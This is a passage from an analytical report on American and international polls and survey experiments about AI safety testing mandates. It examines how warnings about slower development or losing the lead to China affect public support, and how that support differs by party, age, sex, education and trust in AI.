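Polls differ on whether Americans think they have a lead to lose. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. In a 15-country poll by the British firm Public First, which Dahlkamp describes, just over half of Americans saw their country as the dominant AI power. "Dominant" may bring to mind famous companies and money, while "more advanced" suggests technical skill. Pew's respondents could also say "equal" or "not sure," and half of them did.

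When a survey question warns that safety rules could make the United States lose its lead, people who think China is already ahead may find the warning empty, or they may see it as a reason to hurry. None of the published results separate people who react in these two ways.

### Do voters reject the race?

TIME concluded from the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll that American voters disagree with the tech industry's argument that regulation would give China the advantage. There is a reasonable case that voters don't want to race at all. In the Fox poll, only 19% put rapid development and a global lead first, and in most of the polls, more people chose safety even if it meant losing ground to China. In March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) described a poll in which more people supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to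 lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned that poll, is a coalition of creative organizations representing people whose work AI threatens, so it has an interest in strict rules.

The Human Artistry result doesn't show that voters would give up the lead over China for guardrails. If nearly everyone supports guardrails and a smaller majority wants to beat China, most people may want both, and some of them may care more about the lead.

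Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults told Gallup in 2025 that they wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of adults, and about three-quarters of those who chose safety rules, must have given both answers. These figures contradict the claim that the public rejects the AI race. Change Research also found that voters hold both priorities.

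Safety may usually come out ahead of competition with China because people feel more strongly about it. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called human control of AI extremely or very important, while only 43% in Pew's survey said the same of American leadership. The polls asked slightly different questions, but a gap that large suggests that far more people feel strongly about human control than about American leadership. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, the parties disagreed more about competition with other countries than about human control.

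Many people may also doubt that less regulation is the best way to beat China. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people which of two approaches they preferred for keeping a lead over China. Its *AIPI Toplines* (2025) shows that 45% chose export controls and security requirements to hold China back, 25% chose subsidies and less regulation to speed America up, and 30% weren't sure. Because each option combined two policies, some people who wanted less regulation might have avoided the second option because they disliked subsidies. Still, only a quarter chose the approach that included deregulation, which suggests that the warning that safety rules will make America lose to China appeals to a limited share of the public.

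China can also be a reason for rules. The same poll asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies. Supporters said the country needed them to protect vital systems from adversaries like China, and critics said they would deter innovation. Respondents sided with the supporters by 64% to 15%. A similar argument could help a testing mandate if the tests looked for weaknesses that a foreign government could exploit, although testing might delay a model's release and a cybersecurity standard wouldn't necessarily do so.

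TIME also reports that half of voters in the 2024 poll thought the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements." Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The more popular option depends on the United States having the lead. Voters who chose it wanted the country to use that lead to make everyone go carefully, which is very different from giving it up, although people sometimes take the result that way.

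An agreement with China would partly resolve the conflict between safety rules and competition, because it would restrict Chinese companies too. In May 2026, Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. On a separate question, 77% supported President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, and 9% opposed it.

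The wording made the agreement sound easy, with Trump able to "force them to agree to American rules" and America, not China, setting the global standard. In the 2024 poll for America's New Majority Project, 82% of Republicans had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. Republican voters may like the idea of an agreement but doubt that China would keep it. If so, promising one would do little to answer Sacks's objection.

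## Experiments that vary the framing at random

Two large experiments on AI policy have used random assignment, one across seven countries in 2025 and one in the United States in 2018. None of the drops in support described so far, including the gaps between the rival SB 1047 polls, came from comparing randomly assigned groups.

The two experiments show how strongly people prefer safety to innovation when offered both, and how much a short message about China changed opinions in 2018. Neither included a question about a testing mandate. No known study from 2025 or 2026 has randomly varied whether such a question mentioned a cost, a delay or a Chinese lead in AI, and reported the effect.

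### Nine choices between made-up proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from its online panels in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A computer varied three features at random:

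| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Respondents picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and then rated both from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

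The aim of the regulation mattered most. A proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it aimed at safety rather than innovation (95% interval 11.6 to 13.4). That is about four times the effect of either other feature. Proposals were 2.9 points more likely to be chosen if they involved government authorities rather than technology firms, as they were if they set international rather than national rules. The effect of aiming at safety was similar across subjects, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare.

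The ratings were much closer. Proposals for safety averaged about 4.7 out of 7 and proposals for innovation about 4.5. A rating of 4 means "neither support nor oppose," so people mildly supported both on average.

The main limitation for studying trade-offs is that the proposals did not describe safety as delaying a product, raising prices or helping a rival country. Respondents chose between two purposes, so someone could choose safety and assume that innovation would carry on as before. Before each set of choices, respondents read a short, balanced text about AI's possible benefits, such as higher productivity at work, and its possible harms. The workplace text included a warning that AI could replace many jobs, so some people may have understood "safety" there as protection for workers. Opponents of testing mandates argue nearly the opposite, that safety rules would eliminate jobs.

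### What a 12-point lead means

Lundgren and Tallberg present their results mainly as marginal means. The marginal mean for a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, whatever their other features. It was about 56% for proposals that aimed at safety and about 44% for those that aimed at innovation, and the difference is safety's 12.5-point lead.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation 44% of the time, but these figures understate safety's lead because they include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When both aimed at safety, respondents chose one and rejected the other, whatever they thought about safety. Such pairs always produce a rate of exactly 50%, which pulls the overall figures toward 50%.

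How strong the pull is depends on how many pairs had matching aims. If the computer had filled in each feature independently, the aims would have matched in half the pairs, and safety would have won about 62% to 38% in the rest. But the survey software never showed two identical proposals. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, so any proposal could face seven others. Three of those seven shared its aim and four did not. The aims therefore differed in 4/7 of the pairs, or 57%. If *s* is the share of these contests that safety won, then

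56.3% = (3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × *s*)

and *s* is 60.9%. When a safety proposal met an innovation proposal, safety won about 61% to 39%.

The 61% figure is a share of choices, not of people. It could mean that 61% of respondents always chose safety and 39% always chose innovation, or that everyone chose safety about six times in ten. The marginal means can't distinguish these cases, so they don't show that 61% of people put safety first.

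Many of the choices were probably not firm. Respondents picked the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, although the order was random, which suggests that some had weak preferences or weren't reading closely. The first proposal's advantage over the second was 12 points, a little over half the advantage of having a safety aim. This doesn't bias the comparison between safety and innovation proposals, because each type appeared first equally often.

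About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, in which a question about news sources contained an instruction to select only radio and TikTok. Excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger, so inattention explains only a little of why the lead for safety wasn't larger.

### Results by country

The preference for safety varied widely. The table gives the lead for each feature in percentage points and the share of contests that safety won when the aims differed, calculated as above.

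| Country | Safety over innovation (95% interval) | Safety's share when aims differed | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 (19.8 to 24.7) | 69% | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 (19.6 to 22.4) | 68% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 (15.3 to 18.3) | 65% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 (10.8 to 17.6) | 62% | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 (7.5 to 11.1) | 58% | −2.6 | 4.6 |
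| India | 3.0 (−0.2 to 6.2) | 53% | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (−0.2 to 2.7) | 51% | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The lead for safety was not statistically significant in China or India, although Lundgren and Tallberg describe a modest preference for it in India. The Indian estimate is imprecise because relatively few people with little schooling joined the panel there, so the weighting counted some respondents 17 times as much as the average one. Without weights, the preference for safety is significant in both countries, so it is probably real, but small.

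Support for regulation could be strong even where support for safety over innovation was weak. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than people in any other country that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7. Having government authorities write the rules, instead of technology firms, increased their support about eight times as much as a safety aim did. Indian respondents were the least supportive of regulation, at 4.8, and had no clear preference between government and firms.

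The researchers suggest that people in countries with large AI industries and developing economies put more weight on growth. This would fit China and India, but seven countries are too few to test the idea. Alternatively, people in China may see less danger. They were the most likely to call AI an opportunity, and across the whole sample, people who saw AI as an opportunity had a weaker preference for safety. The survey was also translated for each country, and "safety" and "innovation" may not appeal equally in every language.

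The aim of the regulation affected Americans' choices far more than any other feature, and they had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that Americans would choose a proposal that aims for safety, is developed by government and applies internationally over a random alternative about 60% of the time. A proposal that aims for innovation, is developed by firms and applies nationally, which the researchers liken to the current American approach, would be chosen about 40% of the time. Almost all of the 20-point difference comes from the aim.

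### A smaller lead among elites

The researchers also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had a high income and held a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who met none of these three criteria. Elites also preferred safety, but by a margin 8.5 points smaller (interval about 6.3 to 10.7). Their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger than the other group's.

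If policymakers talk mostly to elites like these, they may underestimate how much the wider public cares about safety. But the gap between elites and the public may partly reflect where the elites live. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample counted as having a high income, compared with about 13% in the United States, Britain and Germany. The pooled elite group therefore probably includes many people from India and China, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety. China also had the strongest preference for government. The published description of the comparison mentions no adjustment for country. Comparing elites with the public within each country would show how much of the gap remains.

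The elite comparison was also exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned it before they saw the data. The experiment randomized which proposals people saw, but not their income or education, so it can't show that being wealthier or better educated makes someone care less about safety.

### Why the direct question gave 80% to 9%

When Gallup asked Americans directly in 2025, 80% chose safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose faster development with fewer rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, Americans chose safety over innovation by about 65% to 35%. Support for safety was higher in the Gallup poll even though only Gallup told people about a slowdown.

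Gallup's "unsure" option explains little of the difference. Even if the people who chose it had split evenly, the result would have been about 85% to 15%.

The alternative to safety probably matters more. In Gallup's question, people who chose speed also had to accept "reducing rules for AI safety and data security." In the experiment, a proposal for innovation was still a proposal to regulate AI, possibly by the government, so people who wanted rules of some kind could choose it. Gallup's 80% therefore includes support for having rules at all, whereas the conjoint result is closer to a pure comparison of aims.

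In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards. The poll described the ban in almost the same way both times, so the 42-point difference came mainly from the alternative. Support for a ban on local data centers similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails on AI.

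In a conjoint experiment, people can also choose a proposal for reasons unrelated to the feature of interest. An American who distrusts the government might choose a plan led by technology firms even if it aims at innovation rather than safety, while someone who distrusts the firms might choose a government-led plan with the same aim. These choices largely cancel out in the average, which is why the choice between government and firms seems to matter so little. But because they weren't based on safety, they move the share choosing safety closer to 50%.

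The 65% suggests that when both options include regulation, people favor safety over innovation by a smaller margin than in Gallup's poll. It doesn't mean that Gallup overstated support for safety rules by 15 points. The smaller margin matters for a testing mandate because opponents may propose a different law, such as one that requires companies to publish their safety plans, instead of no law.

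### An experiment on the arms race in 2018

An older experiment did vary what people read about China. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, describe a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 6 to 14, 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A computer then assigned them at random to one of four groups:

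- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalist message presented the argument that the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, especially for military use. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official, who wrote that China had assembled "the basic components required for winning the AI arms race."
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
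- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be a disaster for civilization or, with proper management, a force for good.

Everyone then responded to two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep from falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Common safety standards were given as one example of cooperation.

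| Message | People | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on views on military investment. A chapter of the online edition, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes this as a 27% decrease in agreement, which is easy to misread because the share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, from 49.4% to 46.1%. That change alone is within the margin of error. The share who disagreed changed more clearly, rising by 6 points (interval about 1 to 11).

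The 27% is probably a relative fall in the average answer on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The published percentages give a similar fall of roughly 30%, from about 0.62 to 0.43, among people who gave an opinion. That fall of about a fifth of a point looks large as a percentage because the average started close to zero.

Even this effect could be due to chance. The experiment compared each of three messages with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result could still be as high as one in four. The effect is plausible, since the message was about the danger of racing to deploy military AI, but a second experiment would be needed to confirm it.

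### What the 2018 experiment says about the China objection

The most relevant comparison is between the control group and the group that read the nationalist message, which said China was on course to win. Both groups considered giving up some American advantages to reduce a danger. Agreement with cooperation was 2.6 points lower in the group that read the message, with an interval from about 9 points lower to about 3 points higher, so the message may have had no effect or a modest one.

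That is much less than the 16-point fall in support for limits on AI in the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, which asked the same people about limits before and after two questions about China. But the two results don't necessarily conflict. In the 2018 experiment, the control group also read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured the effect of an extra argument, not of mentioning China at all. If the opening text had already made people worry about China, the nationalist message would probably have changed their views less. The difference between the results gives some reason to suspect that part of the 16-point fall came from the way the poll was set up, but it doesn't show how much.

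Zhang and Dafoe did not test the effect of stating a drawback, because every group read each statement with its "even if" clause. They also didn't ask whether companies should have to test their models. The statement on cooperation mentioned common safety standards, but only alongside joint research, and people could agree with it while opposing any new rule for American companies.

Many respondents seem to have seen no conflict between military investment and cooperation. If they had, those who favored one would have tended to reject the other. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, where −1 would mean that people treated the policies as exact opposites. The correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.12, among people who had read the war-risk message.

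The survey also varied the wording of two other questions at random. One asked a third of respondents whether AI requires careful management, another third whether robots do, and the rest whether both do. Across the three versions, 82% agreed, and changing the term made no detectable difference. For the other question, roughly half the sample rated American AI research and the other half rated Chinese research. About 46% of the first group rated American research above average or best in the world, and 53% of the second group said the same of Chinese research. So even in 2018, many people hearing a warning that the United States could lose its lead wouldn't have been convinced that it had one.

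### Recent studies that come close

The AI Policy Institute says in its June 2026 report that it presented several topics "in multiple framings using split-sample experiments," but it published no effect or interval for any added drawback. Its list of results marks questions that only some respondents answered, such as one for people who had voted in 2024. The questions about national security testing, formal review and required review have no such mark, and none of them has a version that leaves out the drawback. If the institute did give some questions to random halves of the sample, publishing each half's answers would make the report much more useful.

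The pair of questions from Change Research, on slower development and on a lead for China, also lacks a published split-sample comparison.

Zhang and Zu varied foreign competition at random in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a poster for a 2025 conference. In a pilot with 199 Americans, they described a technology, such as an AI chatbot, and varied how advanced it was and what kind of country owned it. Respondents said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use, with higher scores meaning more encouragement. The average score was about 3. Scores were 0.58 points lower when the technology belonged to an undemocratic foreign competitor than when it belonged to the United States, with an interval from about 0.15 to 1.0. The technology's level of advancement had no detectable effect.

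The pilot suggests that people want tighter limits on a rival's technology. It doesn't show whether they would want looser rules for American companies to stay ahead of that rival. Zhang and Zu planned a much larger study in the United States and China, with 2,200 people in each country, but its main question is also about the use of a technology, not safety rules.

The missing experiment could use a sample the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's American one, 2,012 people. Split into two groups, that sample could measure the loss of support from one drawback to within about 4 percentage points. Measuring the effects of delay, higher prices and a Chinese lead separately would take four groups, or about 4,000 people, for the same precision. The questions would also have to describe each drawback specifically, because "slower development" could mean a week or several years, and a respondent who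 accepts a six-month delay might not accept a two-year one.

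## Which groups change their answer

Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's 2025 poll, 88% of Democrats wanted to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed, compared with 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents. Gallup didn't ask the same question without mentioning slower development, so Republicans might have been 9 points behind Democrats anyway.

Groups that support testing less do not necessarily change their answers more when they hear an objection. If support falls from 60% to 58% in one group and from 85% to 70% in another, the second group is still more supportive, even though its support fell much further. Measuring that drop requires two figures for each group, one from a question that mentions a drawback and one from a question that doesn't. Pollsters publish many breakdowns by party, age and sex, but very few include both figures.

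Results for subgroups also have wider margins of error than results for the whole sample. The margin is about 1.7 times as large for a group that makes up a third of the sample, and about 2.4 times as large for the difference between two such groups.

### Party support with and without a drawback

The table shows support without a drawback in the question, then with one.

| Comparison | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
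|---|---|---|---|
| California, July 2024: testing requirement alone; SB 1047 with both sides' arguments | 75% → 71% (−4) | 59% → 51% (−8) | 59% → 44% (−15) |
| California, May and September 2024: SB 1047 with dangers only; with both sides' arguments | 82% → 68% (−14) | 73% → 58% (−15) | 73% → 53% (−20) |
| US, June 2026: required review; review despite warnings of red tape and slower innovation | 70% → 76% (+6) | 62% → 63% (+1) | 62% → 64% (+2) |
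| US, June 2026: required review; review instead of helping companies stay ahead of foreign competitors | 70% → 74% (+4) | 62% → 70% (+8) | 62% → 62% (0) |

None of these is a split sample, and in every row more than the drawback changed between the two questions.

The first row comes from the AI Policy Institute (2024), which asked the same 1,000 Californians both questions. Republican support was 15 points lower for the bill than for testing alone, and Democratic support was 4 points lower. The margin of error was 5.2 points for the whole sample, and the institute didn't publish the number of people in each party. If each party made up a third of the sample, chance alone could make the two drops differ by up to about 17 points, so the 11-point difference isn't reliable.

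Among Republicans, 13% opposed the testing requirement and 33% opposed the bill. Among Democrats, 9% opposed the requirement and 10% opposed the bill. The difference between the 20-point gap among Republicans and the 1-point gap among Democrats is too large to put down to chance.

The bill also made developers liable for catastrophic harm, but only 12% of Republicans opposed that provision when asked about it separately, so dislike of liability can't fully explain Republican opposition to the bill. Even if nobody opposed both provisions, at least 8% of Republicans must have opposed the bill without opposing either one. The case against the bill, which included warnings about red tape and companies leaving, is a likely reason. The word "law" or a general dislike of California's legislature could also have contributed.

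In the second row, the earlier figures come from David Binder Research and the later ones from the poll that AIPI wrote with the skeptic Dean Ball. Each poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If a party makes up a third of each sample, the margin of error on the change in its support is about 9 points, so support was clearly lower in the second poll among all three groups. The drop was 6 points larger among Republicans than among Democrats, but that difference is within its margin of error of about 12 points.

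The last two rows come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which covers 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents. Each group's margin of error is 7 to 8 points. No group's support fell when the question mentioned red tape or foreign competitors. But both questions also gave new reasons for a review, such as the risk of cyberattacks or a comparison with drug testing, which could have offset any loss of support.

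In both California comparisons, support fell more among Republicans than among Democrats. This is some evidence that objections affect Republicans more, but the national poll doesn't show the same pattern.

### Does China divide the parties more than speed?

The White House often argues that regulation would help China, so Republican voters may have heard that objection from politicians they trust. The objection also concerns a goal that more Republicans than Democrats consider important. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

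If China is a more divisive subject than speed, the gap between the parties should be wider when a question mentions China. Testing this requires knowing the gap when a question mentions no drawback, which varies a lot between surveys. CTech, a technology news site, reports a January 2026 survey by Public First for the Financial Times in which 81% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI should be regulated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 80% of 643 Democrats and 58% of 515 Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a 22-point gap. That question asks people to judge the government's record, and Republicans may be reluctant to fault a Republican administration.

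| Drawback in the question | What people supported | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Regulating AI (CTech) | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| None | Required review (AI Policy Institute) | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| None | The view that government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Speed | Keeping safety rules (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Speed | Review like that for new drugs (AI Policy Institute) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
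| Speed | A bill requiring safety tests (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Speed | Formal review by executive order (AI Policy Institute) | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Speed | Current government testing (AI Policy Institute) | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| Rivals | A careful approach over being first (TIME) | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Rivals | Review over staying ahead (AI Policy Institute) | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Rivals | Shared international standards (AI Policy Institute) | 55% | 49% | 6 |

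The two negative gaps come from questions about the Trump administration's own testing and plans. Across the remaining questions, the gap between the parties averages 7 points when the drawback is speed and 6 points when it is competition with rivals, so they give no evidence that competition with China divides the parties more than speed does.

The AI Policy Institute calls the party differences in its 2026 poll negligible. Democrats and Republicans did differ little on the bill requiring safety tests, but they differed by 12 points on each of two similar policies. The margin of error for a gap between the parties is about 10 points, so neither 12-point gap is much larger than chance could produce.

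Of the three questions about rivals in the table, two present an American lead as a benefit of moving fast, and the third is about international agreements, which some Republicans may dislike for other reasons. None simply presents a Chinese lead as a downside of American safety rules. A question that did could well divide the parties more.

In April 2026, Change Research asked whether people wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. It published no percentages, but reported that more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them. In March 2025, when the question said that stricter rules would make American companies less competitive globally, the firm reported majority support among every party's supporters. It didn't report a Republican majority in 2026, which might mean that mentioning China reduced Republican support, or only that the firm worded its summaries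 differently.

Politico's *Poll* (2026) shows that Republican-leaning voters are divided. Among Trump voters who don't identify with the MAGA movement, 54% prioritized safe and well-regulated AI even if China developed AI faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% prioritizing safety and 42% prioritizing speed to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. The article doesn't give the size of either group, so it is unclear whether the 12-point difference in support for safety is reliable.

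Few Trump voters object to AI regulation in general. Only 13% told Politico that the federal government should stay out of AI and let the market decide. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters by ARI (2026), 85% supported mandatory independent security audits of advanced AI systems and 7% opposed them. Respondents were not told of any drawback. Compared with the even split among MAGA voters, this result suggests that a Chinese lead could greatly reduce Republican support for a mandate. But the two polls asked different people about different policies, so the size of the drop is unknown.

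Message tests by the research firm Engagious (2026) may help explain what some of these voters think. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so they seem to object to one-sided rules rather than to all rules.

### Republicans in the Maryland surveys

In 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that each argument against mandatory pre-testing convinced more Republicans than Democrats, an average of 68% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats. The arguments in favor convinced an average of 83% in both parties. Republicans still went on to back pre-testing at a slightly higher rate than Democrats, 84% to 81%.

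That 3-point gap is too small to rely on. The program doesn't give party sizes, but if each party had about 500 respondents, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points. The parties may have been equally supportive, or Democrats slightly more so.

The gap in support between Democrats and Republicans had disappeared by 2025, and this change needs explaining. In 2024, the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 voters and found 88% support among Democrats and 76% among Republicans, a difference well beyond chance.

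One possible cause is the switch from registered voters to all adults, drawn from different panels. The Republicans who joined the second survey may simply have been more favorable to regulation. If so, their support should have risen across the board, but it rose for only three of these five proposals:

| Proposal | Republicans, 2024 → 2025 | Democrats, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing | 76% → 84% | 88% → 81% |
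| Government audits | 74% → 82% | 82% → 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 67% → 77% | 81% → 76% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% → 83% | 85% → 81% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 83% → 83% | 86% → 78% |

Democratic support fell for all five proposals, while Republican support rose only for the three that would let the government look into companies' software. The 2024 figures for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) come from Kull and colleagues.

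This pattern fits the change of president. Joe Biden was in office during the 2024 survey and Donald Trump during the 2025 one, and people may be more willing to let the government inspect companies when their own party runs it. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll also fits this explanation. Republicans were 9 points more supportive than Democrats of the testing the federal government was already doing with AI companies, but Democrats were 8 points more supportive of making review required rather than voluntary. That 17-point swing among the same people is probably not due to chance.

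The change of president explains the Democrats' answers better than the Republicans'. If Republicans had come to trust the officials who would run the tests, fewer of them should have been convinced that those officials would build their own bias into them, but the share rose from 68% to 73%. It also rose among Democrats, from 62% to 69%, as this explanation would predict.

Although support for pre-testing was no lower among Republicans, it was lower in Republican states. In 2025, 74% of people in the most Republican states favored it, compared with 85% in the most Democratic states. Each group was a quarter of the sample, about 300 people, so the 11-point gap has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

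None of this shows which party lost more support after reading the arguments, because the researchers didn't ask for a verdict beforehand.

### Independents who have heard little about AI

Independents were the least supportive group in the Maryland surveys, at 71% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. In 2025, 46% of them had read or heard little or nothing about recent AI developments, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. The published averages imply that about a sixth of the 2025 sample, or 200 people, were independents, so their 63% has a margin of error of about 7 points, much smaller than the gap in support between them and either party.

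Independents were less likely than members of either party to find arguments on either side convincing. On average, the arguments against pre-testing convinced 56% of them, and the arguments in favor convinced 74%. The objections therefore don't seem to explain independents' lower support. A quarter of independents rated the proposal exactly 5 out of 10, or "just tolerable." People who don't follow a subject might well react this way, but the program didn't publish support by familiarity with AI, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

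The fall from 71% to 63% may come from the change in sample. The independents surveyed in 2024 were all registered to vote, and only 26% of them had heard little or nothing about AI. Adding unregistered people probably brought in more people who pay little attention to politics.

Pollsters also define independents differently, so the groups they report are hardly comparable. In the Economic Security Project Action poll on SB 1047, 49 of 1,136 voters counted as independents. Their 77% support has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so it is of little use. The AI Policy Institute counted 305 of 1,007 respondents as independents in 2026, but 62% of those said they leaned toward one of the parties.

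### Age and sex

Polls conflict on whether younger people support testing more than older people do. When Economic Security Project Action described only the dangers that SB 1047 addressed, 86% of 177 voters under 30 supported the bill, compared with 74% of 303 voters aged 65 or older. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 46% of 215 voters under 35 supported a bill requiring safety tests, compared with 83% of 306 voters aged 65 or older. Both gaps are larger than chance would explain. The 2025 Maryland survey found almost no gap, with 84% of people under 35 and 80% of those 65 or older in favor.

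Careless answers may explain part of the low figure for young voters in 2026. The AI Policy Institute weighted respondents by whether they passed attention checks, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. In the same poll, 64% of young voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, so they weren't hostile to restrictions in general.

Older people may lose more support when a question mentions objections, especially about China:

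| Comparison by the AI Policy Institute | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024: testing alone; the bill with both sides' arguments | 62% → 60% (−2) | 71% → 59% (−12) |
| US, 2026: testing bill that might slow innovation; shared standards while China goes unrestricted | 46% → 44% (−2) | 83% → 61% (−22) |

The youngest group is under 45 in the first row and under 35 in the second. The policy changed in both comparisons, so the figures overstate the effect of the objections. Still, other polls give a reason to expect the pattern. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 or older thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of people under 30. The Fox News poll set careful development against a lead over China. Balara reports that voters under 30 were more inclined to caution and those 65 or older more inclined to speed. Majorities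 of both groups chose caution.

Inattention could also explain the result for young people. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it won't react to a change of wording. If more young people did that, their support would look low and steady, as it does in both rows.

The two comparisons point in opposite directions for men and women, so they don't show which sex changes its answer more. In California, support for the bill was lower than support for testing alone by 16 points among men and 1 point among women. In the national poll, the drop was 11 points among 474 men and 22 points among 533 women.

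Other evidence on sex is mostly about the level of support. Women were more likely than men to choose careful development in the Fox poll, and fewer women than men thought it was very important for the country to lead (36% against 50% in Pew's survey). But in the 2025 Maryland survey, 76% of women and 83% of men favored pre-testing, compared with 80% and 81% a year earlier. Women often say they aren't sure, as 19% did on the 2026 testing bill, compared with 12% of men, and this lowers the share of women in favor without raising the share opposed.

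### Income and education

People with higher incomes and more education tend to support testing more. In the 2025 Maryland survey, support was 72% among people with incomes below $30,000 and 87% among those above $150,000. It was 75% among people with no more than a high school education and 93% among those with a postgraduate degree. In the 2024 survey, support similarly rose from 75% to 86% with income and from 69% to 85% with education.

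Support can differ by income even when a question leaves out cost, so an income gap doesn't by itself show that poorer people worry more about companies passing on the cost of tests. In the Economic Security Project Action poll, 75% of voters with incomes below $50,000 supported SB 1047, compared with 82% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. That 7-point gap is barely larger than its margin of error. The gap by education was clearer, with support at 84% among 453 college graduates and 74% among 683 people without a degree.

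No poll gives before-and-after figures by income. In the AI Policy Institute's national poll, support was lower for the shared standards that mentioned China than for the testing bill, and the drop was almost the same for graduates and non-graduates. Support fell from 80% to 64% among 320 graduates and from 66% to 49% among 687 others. In California, it fell 13 points among graduates and 5 among others, but that sample was too small for the difference to be strong evidence. Education clearly affects support for testing, but there is little sign that it affects how many people change their minds.

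Among Californians who work in tech, 60% supported testing alone and 64% supported the bill, so support didn't fall. No sample size was published, so the 4-point difference means little.

### Trust in AI

In Gallup's 2025 poll, 30% of people who wanted to keep safety rules trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. Only about 280 people preferred speed, but the 26-point gap is far larger than the margin of error for that group.

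Those figures make trust look more important than it is, because they show how many people on each side trust AI, not how people who trust AI chose. Overall, 31% of adults trusted AI, and 24% (80% × 30%) both trusted it and wanted to keep the rules. So about 77% (24 ÷ 31) of adults who trusted AI wanted to keep the rules.

| | Keep the rules | Faster development |
|---|---|---|
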